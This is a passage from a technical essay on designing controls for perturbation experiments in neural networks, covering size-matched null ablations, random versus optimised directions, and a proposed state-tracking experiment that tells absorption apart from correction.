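Random vectors could also plausibly improve the model's accuracy without supplying any part of the solution, by making it ignore the prompt's instruction to give only the final number. After a copy, answers that wrote out full reasoning were right 62.5% of the time, while answers with only a number were right 10.8% of the time.

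The paper's headline result, that at least one copy worked for 99.5% of problems in Llama, needs the same control. An average of 650 copies per problem succeeded in the control sample, so the experimenters must have tried more than that. If each of 650 independent attempts had a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 99.9% of problems.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) develops a more thorough control for an image classifier. Mean ablation of a block adds a vector to the stream. The control adds the same vector with its entries shuffled, which preserves its norm and point of entry but destroys its relation to what the block computed. The difference in damage between the ablation and the control is the part that depends on the vector's content.

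The most damaging removal of a block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, but the shuffled versions lowered it by 1.29 points on average. Without this control, the block's computation would have looked important, when the model was only sensitive to disturbance at that position. The test can detect effects of content, since it found clear ones in two other classifiers.

The conclusions of a perturbation experiment can depend on the choice of control. In the first layer of one classifier, shuffling lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, while real removal lowered it by only 1.4, perhaps because shuffling can move large values into coordinates that are normally small. Kousar and Zia therefore added a second control that flips signs at random and keeps every magnitude in place. They also averaged over ten shuffles, because a single shuffle had given an estimated effect of 1.65 points in a block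 where the average was 0.32. Since a non-significant difference doesn't establish equality, they decided in advance how small an effect had to be to count as absent.

### What each design supports

| Design | What it can support | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | How tiny changes grow, shrink and turn near one state | Larger changes can behave differently, and an average over texts may describe none of them |
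| Graded noise | The dose at which later states or outputs begin to change | Growth of the hidden state can look like recovery |
| Feature directions | Whether the model treats some directions differently from others | The directions may differ in natural variation, or only approximate the model's features |
| Removal of a component | Whether the rest of the model offsets the loss | The dose depends on the text and on the replacement, so removals aren't calibrated |
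| Repeated steering | Whether a sustained push changes behaviour | The state has little chance to recover, and changed text carries the effect forward |

None of these designs is enough to support a general claim about robustness. Derivatives, for example, describe the response but do not locate the edge of a plateau. Graded noise can locate the edge, but only in the directions tested.

### Random noise and chosen directions

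Robustness to random noise is weak evidence of robustness in the most damaging direction. Suppose again that the right answer leads by 1, and that this lead shrinks only along a single direction, by 1 for each unit the state moves. The state has 4,096 dimensions. A perturbation slightly longer than 1 in that direction changes the answer, but a random perturbation of length 10 typically moves the state only 0.16 along it. To change the answer, the random perturbation's movement in that direction would have to be more than six standard deviations from the average, which has a chance of less than one in ten billion. An experimenter could therefore run a million random trials without seeing the answer change, even though a perturbation about a tenth as long in the damaging direction would change it.

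Optimisation finds such directions easily. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that drove neurons out of range, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. A direction chosen this way can also exaggerate a model's fragility, because the search may find a pathway that no text activates. In GPT-2 small, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of successes that relied on the planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. A search for damaging directions could use the same penalty.

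Very large random doses cause a different problem, because the noise can overwhelm the input. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, added noise to the activations of image classifiers. The predictions still depended on the image when the noise was small, but as it grew large they settled into a distribution that depended on the model and not on the image. An output that stops changing as the dose increases may therefore no longer depend on the input.

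### When the perturbation is a correction

Absorption is desirable when the perturbation is an error, but a model that absorbs a correction keeps its mistake. This may have happened in the function-vector experiment, where the shuffled prompt misled the model and supplying the state from the correct prompt hardly changed the answer.

Shih and colleagues didn't follow the difference between the runs through the later layers, so we can't be certain that those layers cancelled the correction. The shuffled examples were still in the context, so attention could have brought the wrong information back. Alternatively, the copied state may not yet have contained much of the answer, since it was copied after block 7 or 8. Copying the state at every remaining layer doesn't distinguish these explanations, because copying it at the last layer gives the correct prompt's next-token prediction whatever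 happens in between. A failed correction can also mean that the researcher chose the wrong layer, as the layers where states are most displaced aren't always the ones where restoring them helps.

A paired experiment could test whether a model treats errors and corrections differently. Suppose a clean state and a corrupted state are 4 units apart. The researcher moves the clean run 2 units towards the corrupted state and, separately, moves the corrupted run 2 units towards the clean one. If later layers remove 75% of both changes, the model resists changes whether or not they help. A usefully robust model would remove more of the change towards the corrupted state than of the change towards the clean one.

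### A stronger experiment

The state-tracking task is well suited to combining these controls because the correct next state is known for every edit. The main perturbation would replace the state at one token with a natural state that has the opposite bit. A natural state with the same bit, at the same distance from the original, would control for both size and naturalness. Perturbations of equal length in shuffled, random and optimised directions would show how the response depends on direction. Each should be applied at several sizes, such as 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the natural distance between states with opposite bits, to show where the response changes.

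Applying the same perturbations to a model with random weights would show how much of the internal response comes from the architecture alone. That model can't do the task, so a model trained only on final answers would be a useful second baseline.

Before any perturbation, the researcher should fit regions to clean runs, freeze them, and check that they distinguish the two values of the bit. After the perturbation, the model should first process identical text in all runs and then generate freely, to separate the effect of the stored states from that of changed text.

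At every later layer, the researcher would record which region the state occupies and the absolute and relative distance between the runs. They would also record the next bit the model writes. If the model absorbs the perturbation, the absolute distance should shrink, the state should return to its original region, and the next bit should follow from the original state. If the model reorganises, the state should move into the region for the opposite bit, and the model should correctly apply the next move from there. If the computation breaks down, the state would probably leave the usual regions, and the next bit would no longer depend correctly on the move.

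The layer at which an edited state returns to normal also matters. In one version of the task, Shih and colleagues removed 94% of the edit's effect by blocking a single attention connection at layer 22, which carries the current bit to the next prediction. An edit at layer 12 that has faded by layer 20 would have little left to pass on through that connection. If the edit fades only at layer 25, the edited token may look normal at the final layer even though the wrong bit has already reached the prediction.
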